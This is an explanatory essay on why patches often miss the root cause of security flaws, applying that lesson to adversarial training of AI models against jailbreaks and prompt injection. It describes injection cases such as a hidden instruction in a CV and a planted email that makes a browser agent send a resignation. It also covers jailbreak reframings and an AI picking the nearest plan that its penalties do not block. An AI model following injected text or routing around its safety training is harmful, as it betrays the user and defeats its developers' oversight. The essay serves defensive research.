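# Patching instances versus eliminating vulnerability classes in trained AI systems

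## Patches, vulnerability classes and adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers make a machine-learning model more resistant to attack by attacking it during training and adjusting it until it behaves correctly anyway. This is the usual repair when somebody finds a weakness in a trained AI system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for a browser agent, a model that opens web pages and acts on them for a user. When an automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company trains the model against it and releases the retrained model to every user. OpenAI calls this patching, a term from software security, where a *patch* is a change made in response to a particular reported flaw. Software engineers have long known that a patch can stop the reported attack without removing the flaw that allowed it.

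### One flaw and three repairs

A web page asks a customer for a user name and shows the balance of that customer's account. Behind the page, a program looks up the balance by sending a database a query in SQL, the standard command language for such databases. In the flawed version, adapted here from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* (OWASP is a non-profit foundation for web security), the program builds its query by joining pieces of text:

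`"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"`

In SQL injection, an attacker types input that a database runs as part of a command. If a customer types "tom", the database returns Tom's balance. An attacker instead types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a condition that is true of every customer. The database receives a single line of text, and nothing in it marks where the programmer's words end and the attacker's begin, so it runs the whole line and returns every customer's balance.

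The attacker's text is an *exploit*, a concrete input that uses a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* is the property of the program that makes the exploit work, in this case that it pastes visitors' text into commands. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

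Suppose the developer finds the attack in a log and adds a filter that rejects exactly that input. That input no longer works, but the attacker can add a space, or swap the always-true condition for a different one, and read the balances again. The new input is a *variant*, an attack that works for the same reason as one the developer has already patched.

A more careful developer filters a whole family of inputs, for instance by neutralising every quotation mark before it reaches the query. This technique, called escaping, stops an unlimited number of strings, including many that nobody has thought of yet. But the program still joins text into commands. If a query looks up a bare account number, there are no quotation marks around the value, so an attacker doesn't need one to break out. OWASP marks escaping as "strongly discouraged" and won't guarantee that it prevents every injection. In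 a joint alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US agencies CISA and the FBI acknowledge that cleaning the input may prevent some attacks, but describe the techniques as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass.

The remaining repair changes how the program talks to the database. The developer writes a *parameterised query*:

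`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program defines this command first, with the question mark as a placeholder for a value, and passes in the visitor's text separately. The database only compares that text with the stored names. If the attacker types the old exploit, the database looks for a customer whose name is that entire text and finds none. The developer doesn't need a list of attacks. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004.

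A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, and for those OWASP advises developers to pick from a short list in the program's own code. Placeholders also protect only the queries that use them, so one forgotten query built by joining text brings the flaw back. CISA and the FBI therefore want manufacturers to enforce their use through shared code libraries and automatic checks. They point out that SQL injection was still on the 2023 lists of the most dangerous and most stubborn software weaknesses, nearly two decades after MySQL's release.

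A *vulnerability class* is a set of vulnerabilities with the same cause, such as all the places where a program runs user data as a command. The security industry catalogues individual flaws in particular products under CVE numbers and classes under CWE numbers (SQL injection is CWE-89).

Both filters *suppress* the weakness. They stop known exploits but leave the cause in place, so new exploits can still reach it. The parameterised query *removes* the cause, so no exploit of that class works, known or unknown. A developer who only re-runs the attack from the log cannot see the difference, because that attack fails after any of the three repairs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports one trial in which a test confirmed that a code change had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the change and succeeded again. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited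 In-The-Wild in 2020*, an analysis for Google's Project Zero, Stone calls a patch complete only if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and covers every variant. Vendors had missed this standard often enough that 6 of the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix) detected that year were closely related to flaws already public.

### Weights in place of code

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, governed by numbers called *weights*, which can run into the billions. A training procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It measures how wrong the model's output is on an example, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A trained model has no faulty line of code to rewrite, because one mistaken answer depends on a great many weights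 that also produce the correct answers.

Security engineers have tried to fit such systems into existing vulnerability catalogues, with odd results. Apple once received a CVE number for a flaw in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, and said it had fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that Apple had released no details. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published a vulnerability note about gradient descent itself. The note lists no vendor, since nobody owns the algorithm, and offers no specific practical solution. Several of the centre's analysts thought gradient descent should be catalogued as a class of vulnerability rather than as an individual flaw.

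Spring and colleagues write that researchers cannot isolate the root cause of a given vulnerability in a model, so "we do not know what lines of code to change". This blurs the distinction software teams rely on between a *fix*, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a *mitigation*, which leaves the code in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. Retraining changes the faulty component, the weights, but no one can then identify what it removed. Little had changed five years later, when NIST (2025), the US standards institute, described many defences for AI systems as empirical, meaning that they are adopted because they appear to work and have no security proof.

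### What attackers do to models

The oldest of the attacks discussed here is the *adversarial example*, an input designed to make a model err. It is usually an ordinary input with a small alteration. For example, an attacker might make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Such attacks can also work with physical objects. CERT/CC cites a 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

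A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers mostly use jailbreaks to get content that could harm the public.

In *prompt injection*, the user is more often the victim. The attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of the user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it. In another case, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent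 sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but David C argues that the resemblance is superficial. He also warns that filtering for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### The min-max formula

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

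Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $x$ an input such as an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution the examples come from. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how far the model's output on $x$ is from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The expression does not include an attacker, and a model can have a very low average loss even if a tiny change to almost any input would fool it.

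Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker into the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. In the inner part, $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, $\min_\theta$, the developer picks the weights that minimize the average loss under these changes.

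One round of training goes as follows. The developer's program takes a batch of labelled images and holds the weights still. For each image it searches for a harmful change, by a method called projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

In this rule $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss; $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps that direction and drops the gradient's size; $\alpha$ is the step length; and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to its edge. For example, a pixel might start at brightness 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, it moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection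 returns it to 128.

The program then replaces each image with its attacked version, keeps the correct label, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. On the next batch, it searches for attacks again, using the updated weights. An older method uses less computation by taking only a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the loss stays small under every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack fools the model. A real system may not have this guarantee, because the search can find a bad change but cannot certify that it is the worst one. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training as the only well-tested defence against adversarial examples, but says that it makes attacks much harder without ensuring that the model is safe from them.

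For language models, $\mathcal{S}$ is hard to define. A jailbreak or an injected instruction can be any text, not just a small alteration of an existing input, and nobody has a neat mathematical description of the texts that matter. Developers therefore have to replace the inner search with something else. Some train on a collection of attacks that worked before, perhaps on other models. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this sharply from training that searches for attacks inside the training loop, because a collection does not change when the weights do. Others build a second model to generate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for *red-teaming* (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and then used to generate prompt injections for training GPT‑5.6.

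### How testers measure robustness

Calling a model robust means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the web form above, the attacker can type anything, sees only the page that comes back, and can try any number of times. OpenAI sets a threat model for each of GPT‑Red's practice scenarios, specifying which text the attacker controls (part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email) and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) proposes that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send it queries.

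Researchers disagree about how closely the small-change threat model matches real attackers. Spring and colleagues object that computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, so an attacker who can alter a file at all can alter all of it, and has no reason to stop at $\varepsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede the mismatch, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, and that researchers can make progress on a precise problem.

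The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. The rate depends on whether a case is one attempt or several. OpenAI averages over single attempts when it tracks GPT‑Red's success against successive models, but real attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 1% success rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

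The rate also depends on how the attacker works. A *fixed attack* is one the tester prepares in advance and does not change in response to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one the tester designs or searches for against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues tried both on two defences that rearrange or mark the text a model receives, without retraining the model. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to fixed attacks necessary, but say a developer can learn very little from it. They also calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, which an attacker can still find by searching for it.

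With these definitions, we can ask what a good result after retraining means. An early version of GPT‑Red discovered a kind of prompt injection that worked on GPT‑5.1 more than 95% of the time. According to OpenAI, it works on GPT‑5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The model may have become better at distinguishing its user's wishes from other people's text, in which case new kinds of attack should also fail more often. Or it may have learned to recognise only this kind of attack, as a filter with one more rule would, in which case the next kind will work as well as this one did. The question is which of these outcomes adversarial training produces, and under what conditions.

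## How often patched software flaws return as variants

Software engineers have patched flaws one at a time for decades, and the best-known figures on how often those flaws come back are from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. The team also keeps a list of zero-days that attackers have been caught using. Maddie Stone, then a researcher on the team, counted the variants on that list.

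### Google's counts

Stone's count for 2020 was the first. In June 2022, Stone (2022) published a count for the first half of that year, and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) gave the full-year figure.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Chance alone could explain the rise from 25% to 41%, because the samples are small. Google offers other explanations and suspects a combination of them: defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, attackers may be exploiting more variants, or vendors may be patching less thoroughly. The half-year figure of 50% also looks high in hindsight, since only 8 of the 23 zero-days that came to light later in the year (35%) were variants.

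Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so the vendors had already learned from real attacks that these weaknesses were worth exploiting.

There is no variant count for 2021, but Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, judged only 2 of that year's 58 zero-days to be novel. Most of the other 56 followed familiar patterns in familiar parts of the software. That is a much looser resemblance than sharing a cause with a particular patched flaw, so they were not necessarily variants.

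The latest comparable figure for the share of variants is from 2022, because the headline findings of Google's reviews for 2023 and 2025 cover who is attacking which products and don't give a share. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, counted 97 zero-days for 2023. Scoop's *Enterprise Security In The Crosshairs* gives Google's count for 2024 as 75, and Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025. Charrier and colleagues also report that SQL injection was still a common way into companies' web-facing equipment in 2025.

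The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors, gives a lower figure than Google. Its communications manager, Dustin Childs, told Hurley (2022) that 10–20% of the flaws it was buying came from faulty or incomplete patches. This figure covers flaws that researchers find and sell, while Google's covers flaws that attackers use. The Initiative normally gives vendors 120 days before it publishes a flaw, but it considered this problem serious enough to cut that to between 30 and 90 days when a bad patch was to blame (Gorenc, 2022, *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*).

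### What counts as a variant

Stone compared the code behind each new zero-day with the code behind earlier flaws to see how much an attacker would have to change to get from one to the other. Sometimes very little had to change. In 2019, attackers exploited a Windows program that handles printing for older applications. By sending it one type of message, they could make it copy data to any place in its memory. The 2020 version of the attack did the same with a different type of message.

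FreeType, a library that draws fonts, reads an image's width and height as 32-bit numbers, shortens them to 16 bits, and reserves memory based on the result. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher showed that a large image could make the library reserve too little memory. FreeType's developers added a size check, but they placed it after the shortening step, so it tested only the shortened numbers. In 2020 attackers used an image whose dimensions passed the check once shortened. Stone points out that the same check a few lines earlier would have stopped both attacks.

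Whether other cases count depends on judgement. Stone's six for 2020 include a flaw in Apple's font code that resembles one reported to Microsoft in 2014. Both companies had started from the same Adobe code more than twenty years earlier, and Stone concedes that Apple might not have been expected to notice Microsoft's patch. She also doubts that anyone exploited the Firefox flaw on her list, since nobody she knows of has managed to trigger it without shutting down the program. Excluding the Firefox case and reclassifying the Apple one lowers the count to 4 of 23, or 17%.

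The 2022 list is broader still, because it includes flaws that came back after a good patch. Stone (2022) traced one through the change history of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. Its developers fixed the flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. A test that checked for the old flaw after every change could have caught the 2016 mistake. Such a test would not have helped with FreeType, where the original attack stayed blocked.

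### One Chrome flaw and its patches

Chrome runs web pages' JavaScript in an engine called V8. A script keeps its data in objects, which are collections of named properties. When a script accesses a property of certain objects that the browser supplies, V8 calls an extra routine called an interceptor, which can cause the page's own code to run in the middle of the operation.

Google Project Zero's *CVE-2022-1096* explains how the bug works. When a script assigns a value to a property that does not exist yet, V8 looks for the property, finds nothing, and calls the interceptor. The page's code then runs and creates the property. V8 doesn't look again when it resumes, so it adds the same property a second time. This corrupts the object, and attackers used the corrupted object to run their own code through the browser.

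A researcher reported a bug in one of these interceptors in 2016 (CVE-2016-5128). Five years later, attackers exploited a flaw in the same interceptor, CVE-2021-30551. *CVE-2021-30551 chromium-browser* (Suckevicz, 2021) lists the fix in version 91.0.4472.101, released that June. The patch called an existing V8 function, which handles objects that change mid-operation, after the interceptor had finished. But the code at that point has separate branches for properties an object inherits and properties of its own, and the patch covered only the inherited ones.

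In March 2022 Google patched a new zero-day, CVE-2022-1096. Attackers had exploited the branch that the 2021 patch left unchanged, using a different browser object, which holds style settings. Project Zero thinks they probably found the flaw by reading the 2021 patch, which made the unchanged branch easy to spot. The second patch moved the call to the safe function so that it covered both branches.

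The patch for CVE-2022-1096 left the same fault in another V8 function. The patched code runs when a script assigns a property directly, but JavaScript also has a built-in command for defining a property, which V8 handles in the unpatched function. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero found this second flaw, and Wiz's *CVE-2022-1232* dates the discovery to 30 March, five days after the patch. In his report, listed on Packet Storm as *Chrome: Incomplete fix for CVE-2022-1096*, he notes that an attacker only had to replace one line to make the old exploit work again. Google fixed the second flaw as CVE-2022-1232.

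| Flaw | How the attack reached the fault | What its patch left open |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-30551 | Assigning an inherited property | Properties that belong to the object itself |
| CVE-2022-1096 | Assigning the object's own property | The separate command for defining a property |
| CVE-2022-1232 | Using the command for defining a property | No further variant in Project Zero's account |

All three flaws occur because V8 makes a check, lets somebody else's code run, and then still relies on that check. Project Zero calls this a fundamental problem for any software that runs scripts. Chrome has a broader defence that forbids page scripts from running during critical operations, but engineers must identify each of those operations, and any they miss stays exposed.

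### Why patches miss the cause

A vendor usually learns of a flaw from a demonstration exploit, and the quickest repair is to block what that exploit does. Microsoft's patches for JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, show how narrow such repairs can be. JScript frees memory that a script no longer needs, but it failed to track some variables, so a script could keep using memory that JScript had already freed. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group of attackers exploited four flaws of this type with the same method. They only had to find another variable that JScript wasn't tracking, or another point at which the tracking failed. Even the original demonstration still worked after Microsoft's September 2019 patch. Microsoft patched a fifth flaw of this type in April 2020.

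*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel*, a 2025 study, found three common reasons why security fixes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were incomplete. Some developers misread the cause of the bug because the way the program crashed misled them, some overlooked similar modules elsewhere in the kernel, and some made a new mistake while writing the fix.

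Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was and what the developer considered when fixing it. In *Mind the Gap*, Beer (2022) expects that as long as vendors neglect root causes, attackers will try to revive known flaws before looking for new ones, because this is easier.

Time and incentives also affect how thoroughly vendors fix flaws. In MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, Stone says that most security teams are short of time and resources, and that if their priorities are also wrong, they check only the specific flaw in front of them. John Simpson of the security firm Trend Micro described vendors who fixed one line of code and left the same type of flaw on the next. Childs blames companies that would rather have their engineers work on the next version of the product.

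More time does not guarantee a better patch, though. In 2019 Chrome's developers fixed a flaw in how V8 handles loops that count with infinite numbers. They assumed that a loop's step size stays the same while the loop runs, but a script can change it, so an attacker could use the flaw again by altering only a couple of lines. The developers then wrote a more cautious patch, which introduced a new vulnerability. Vendors also have to weigh thoroughness against speed, since users remain exposed while engineers investigate.

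### Looking for variants on purpose

Defenders, like attackers, can search for variants of a known flaw. In *variant analysis*, a researcher works out what caused the flaw and then looks for the same cause elsewhere. They might read all the code around the flaw, search the whole program for the same pattern, or find out why automated tests missed it.

One exploited flaw led researchers to six more in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chip, which many Android phones use. In 2022 Stone gave colleagues a preview of a talk that mentioned the original flaw. Jann Horn, another Project Zero researcher, started reading the driver's code and found five more exploitable flaws in three weeks. GitHub's *Rooting with root cause* (2023) then studied the cause of one of Horn's five and found another flaw in the same driver.

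Variant analysis can also improve the tools that search for flaws. Groß, who works on V8's security, describes a flaw that the automatic tester Fuzzilli could not have found because it never produced the kind of code that triggers the flaw. Project Zero found a similar flaw nearby, and Fuzzilli now produces that kind of code, so it is more likely to find later flaws that depend on it.

But finding a variant before attackers do doesn't protect users if the fix doesn't reach their devices. Arm repaired the five flaws Horn found within weeks, yet when Project Zero later checked its own Mali test phones, all of them were still vulnerable. In December 2020, two researchers studying an earlier zero-day found a related flaw in Apple's systems. Apple fixed it in test versions of its newer systems, but in 2021 attackers used it against an older version of macOS.

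### What the counts leave out

Google can count only the attacks that somebody detects and makes public. Twelve of the zero-days on the 2021 list came from anonymous reporters, and would probably have stayed unknown if Apple and Google's Android team had not begun to mark exploited flaws in their security notices. The missing attacks could bias the variant share in either direction. A defender who knows an old flaw may recognise its variants more easily, which would inflate the share. But an investigator who has only part of an exploit may miss its connection to an earlier flaw, which would lower the share.

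Google's count for 2022 also grew from 41 to 62 when it merged its list with that of Mandiant, a security company it had bought. If the longer list contains all of the original 41, it adds 21 flaws, and nobody has published how many of those were variants. The share of variants for that year could then be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 21 were, to 61%, if all were.

Google's count starts from attacks, so even a perfect count would not show how often patches fail. Measuring that requires following a set of patches to see what happened to each. Suppose the 17 variants of 2022 came from a pool of 5,000 earlier patches. Fewer than one patch in 290 would have led to a known attack. The rest might all have been sound, or many might have been faulty but never tested by an attacker.

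Studies that start from patches suggest that most patches fix the flaw they were written for, but that failures are fairly common. Roughly 7% of security fixes in open-source software are incomplete, judging from a sample that researchers checked by hand, and half of the incomplete ones took six months or more to correct. The 7% figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers could recognise an incomplete fix only if someone had later completed it. Attackers can choose which patches to target, so even a small share of incomplete fixes can give them a way in.

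### Whether the flaws run out

Patching flaws one by one could still make a program safe eventually if it contains few enough of them. Eric Rescorla doubted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He used public records for several operating systems to check whether people found flaws in a given release less often over time, and saw no clear sign that they did. If so many flaws remain, he argued, publishing a patch may do more harm than good, because it reveals a flaw that attackers would probably never have found themselves, while many users have yet to install the patch.

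Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers strongly emphasized security, and worked out when each flaw had entered the code. Of the flaws reported in this period, 62% were already there at the start. The rate of reports about these old flaws fell, but slowly, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

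Their method suits the question better than Rescorla's because it separates old code from new. But the decline applies only to untouched code in one unusually careful project, and new code kept bringing new flaws. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of untouched code, since retraining can shift weights throughout the model.

Researchers have also approached the question through rediscovery, meaning how often two people find the same flaw independently. Suppose that one team finds $n_1$ flaws in a program, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number $N$ is roughly

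$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 20 of them are the same, there are probably about 500 flaws in total. If only 6 are the same, the total is probably nearer 1,700, and fixing everything one team found would still leave 94 of the other team's 100 flaws.

Two 2017 studies reached different estimates of how often separate people find the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in browsers and Android, and found that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year.

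Much of the gap may come from the kinds of flaw involved. People who report flaws to vendors often use similar tools on the same popular products, so they tend to find the same flaws. The owner of a secret stockpile wants flaws that others will miss. Both figures may be right for their own setting. If so, public bug hunting removes many of the flaws that ordinary researchers would find, but fewer of those that a well-funded attacker is saving.

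By 2022 Google saw signs that such collisions were becoming more frequent, including among attackers, though it could not measure the rate. Project Zero heard from several sources that Horn's Mali flaws matched flaws already for sale. Collisions help defenders, because one patch may disable several attackers' exploits. They are weaker evidence that flaws are running out, because researchers who read the same publications will look in the same places. The formula above assumes that flaws are equally easy to find. When everyone follows the same leads, $m$ goes up and the estimate of $N$ is too low.

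A vendor can also cut off a supply of flaws by making a whole type useless to attackers. About half of the known exploitable bugs in Chrome used to be use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. After Google added a general protection against these, Stone, Semrau and Sadowski found none among the eight Chrome zero-days of 2023. That was the first year without one since Google began seeing zero-days in Chrome.

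### AI-assisted searches

Language models are well suited to variant analysis because a known flaw gives them a concrete pattern to look for. In 2024, Google developers gave their AI agent, Big Sleep, a set of recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. It found an exploitable memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed before it appeared in an official release.

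A 2025 test by the security researcher Sean Heelan shows that such searches are promising but unreliable. Heelan had found a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and he tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. When given only the relevant code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. When given much more of the code, it found the flaw less often but reported a similar one that Heelan hadn't known about. He realized from the new flaw that the fix he had proposed for the first was not enough.

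A success rate of 8% makes it hard to tell when a program has run out of flaws. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts would miss this flaw 43% of the time, so a clean result from a small audit is weak evidence that no flaws remain. Stronger models will miss less, but they may also find flaws that earlier models could never have found, which would raise the count again for a program that seemed to have few left.

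AI has so far been less dependable at writing patches. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 1Password gave models information about new flaws, some of it wrong, and asked them for fixes. On average, only 26% of the patches removed the vulnerability without weakening security elsewhere or making unwanted changes to the program, though results varied widely between programs. Attackers can use the same models to study each patch, and Charrier and colleagues expect AI to help attackers find flaws and develop exploits faster.

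## Suppressing a weakness versus removing it

Stone could classify two zero-days as variants because she could read the code behind both, though some cases still depended on her judgement. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. Developers have to decide which attacks belong to a class before they can say that retraining removed it.

### What counts as one class

In a hypothetical jailbreak, a user asks for a scene from a novel in which a chemist teaches an apprentice a procedure that the developer has trained the model not to explain. The developer retrains the model on this attack and thousands of near-copies, and the attack stops working. One person then changes the novel to a film script and the chemist to a pharmacist, and the retrained model refuses. Another drops the fiction and asks the model to restore the missing lines of a damaged historical document describing the same procedure,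 and the model restores them.

Whether the developer removed a class of attacks depends on how one groups them. Grouping by *wording* puts together texts that share words or phrases. Grouping by *strategy* puts together attacks that use the same trick, which in the original attack is fiction. Grouping by *internal cause* puts together attacks that work through the same mechanism inside the model. If this model checks for harmful requests only when it begins an ordinary answer, for instance, then attacks that let it begin with a scene or a document instead belong to the same class. Grouping by *threat model* puts together every attack available to a particular attacker, such as any text that a user can type.

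| Grouping | Is the film script in the class? | Is the document in the class? | Did retraining remove the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No | No | Yes, if all near-copies fail |
| Strategy | Yes | No | Yes, if all other fiction fails too |
| Internal cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threat model | Yes | Yes | No |

Grouping attacks by wording makes a class easy to check, but an attacker can change the wording with little effort, so removing the class achieves little. Grouping them by strategy is more useful, and the training method PIPETTE keeps a dictionary of strategies. But people choose the names of the strategies, and these categories may not match how the model responds. It may respond differently to two kinds of fiction, or respond to fiction and old documents in the same way.

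Defining a class by its internal cause is closest to the software definition. On the web form, a programmer could point to the line of code that made every injection possible. In a model, researchers have to find the cause by experiment, and it may differ from one model to the next. Defining a class by threat model doesn't require finding the cause, and it covers what users care about, since an attack harms them however it works. But the attacks it covers may have many causes, so a developer can remove several and still have an unsafe model. A claim of removal is therefore useful only if the developer states which cause is gone and which attackers that stops.

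### Bugs or features

For adversarial images, researchers have a candidate for the internal cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Suppose a classifier sorts images into two categories, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A *feature* is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if that number tends to agree with the label:

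$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. It might be a faint texture, common in photographs of cats, that an attacker can erase or fake with changes too small to see.

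Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by training a classifier on images that look mislabelled to people. They took images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for another category, chosen at random. They then labelled each image with that wrong category, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images correctly labelled about 63% of normal test images, where guessing would give 10%. Only the slight alterations connected the images to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help identify each category in normal images.

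If this account is right, adversarial training has to stop a model from using information that makes it more accurate, which is harder than deleting a mistake. The account also explains why an attack on one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

It doesn't cover every adversarial example, however. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images whose alterations carried no such patterns, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. So attacks within the same small limit $\varepsilon$ can have different causes, and a developer could remove one cause without removing the other.

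### The argument from software

Someone who expects retraining to fail, as many patches have, can argue that a training set contains finitely many attacks and attackers can search beyond them. On this view, the model learns the surface features its training examples share, not why the attacks work, so attackers will find ones the training missed and the weakness will return.

No training set can include every possible attack, but this is a problem only if the model fails to generalise from the examples it was trained on. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. There are also far too many harmless questions to train on, yet models routinely answer questions that nobody has asked before.

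Attackers search beyond the training set, and the most promising place to look is just outside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the same pattern in systems that pursue a goal. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers see an AI choose a bad plan and add a penalty that rules it out. The AI may then choose the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. An attacker who rewords a blocked jailbreak does much the same, although in Yudkowsky's setting the AI itself does the searching. How soon the attacker succeeds depends on how much the training blocked.

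The remaining claim, that models learn surface features, decides the argument, and there is good evidence that they can. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built models that could count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to count another. In some training sets, the count of the new letter was always higher than the count of the old one by a fixed number. A model could then count the old letter, add the fixed number, and get every training example right without learning the new task, but it would fail as soon as the difference changed. Models tend to take such shortcuts when they are simple enough.

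A model trained to refuse a set of jailbreaks can learn a similar shortcut. If all the attacks mention novels and few of the harmless examples do, the model can learn to refuse requests about novels. It would then refuse the original attacks because they mention novels rather than because they are harmful, and would probably refuse some harmless requests from novelists too.

The main objection is that training can generalise to attacks nobody has found, while a code patch does only what its programmer wrote. Safety training clearly generalises to some extent. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to none. Meta could not have trained the model on every way of making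 such requests.

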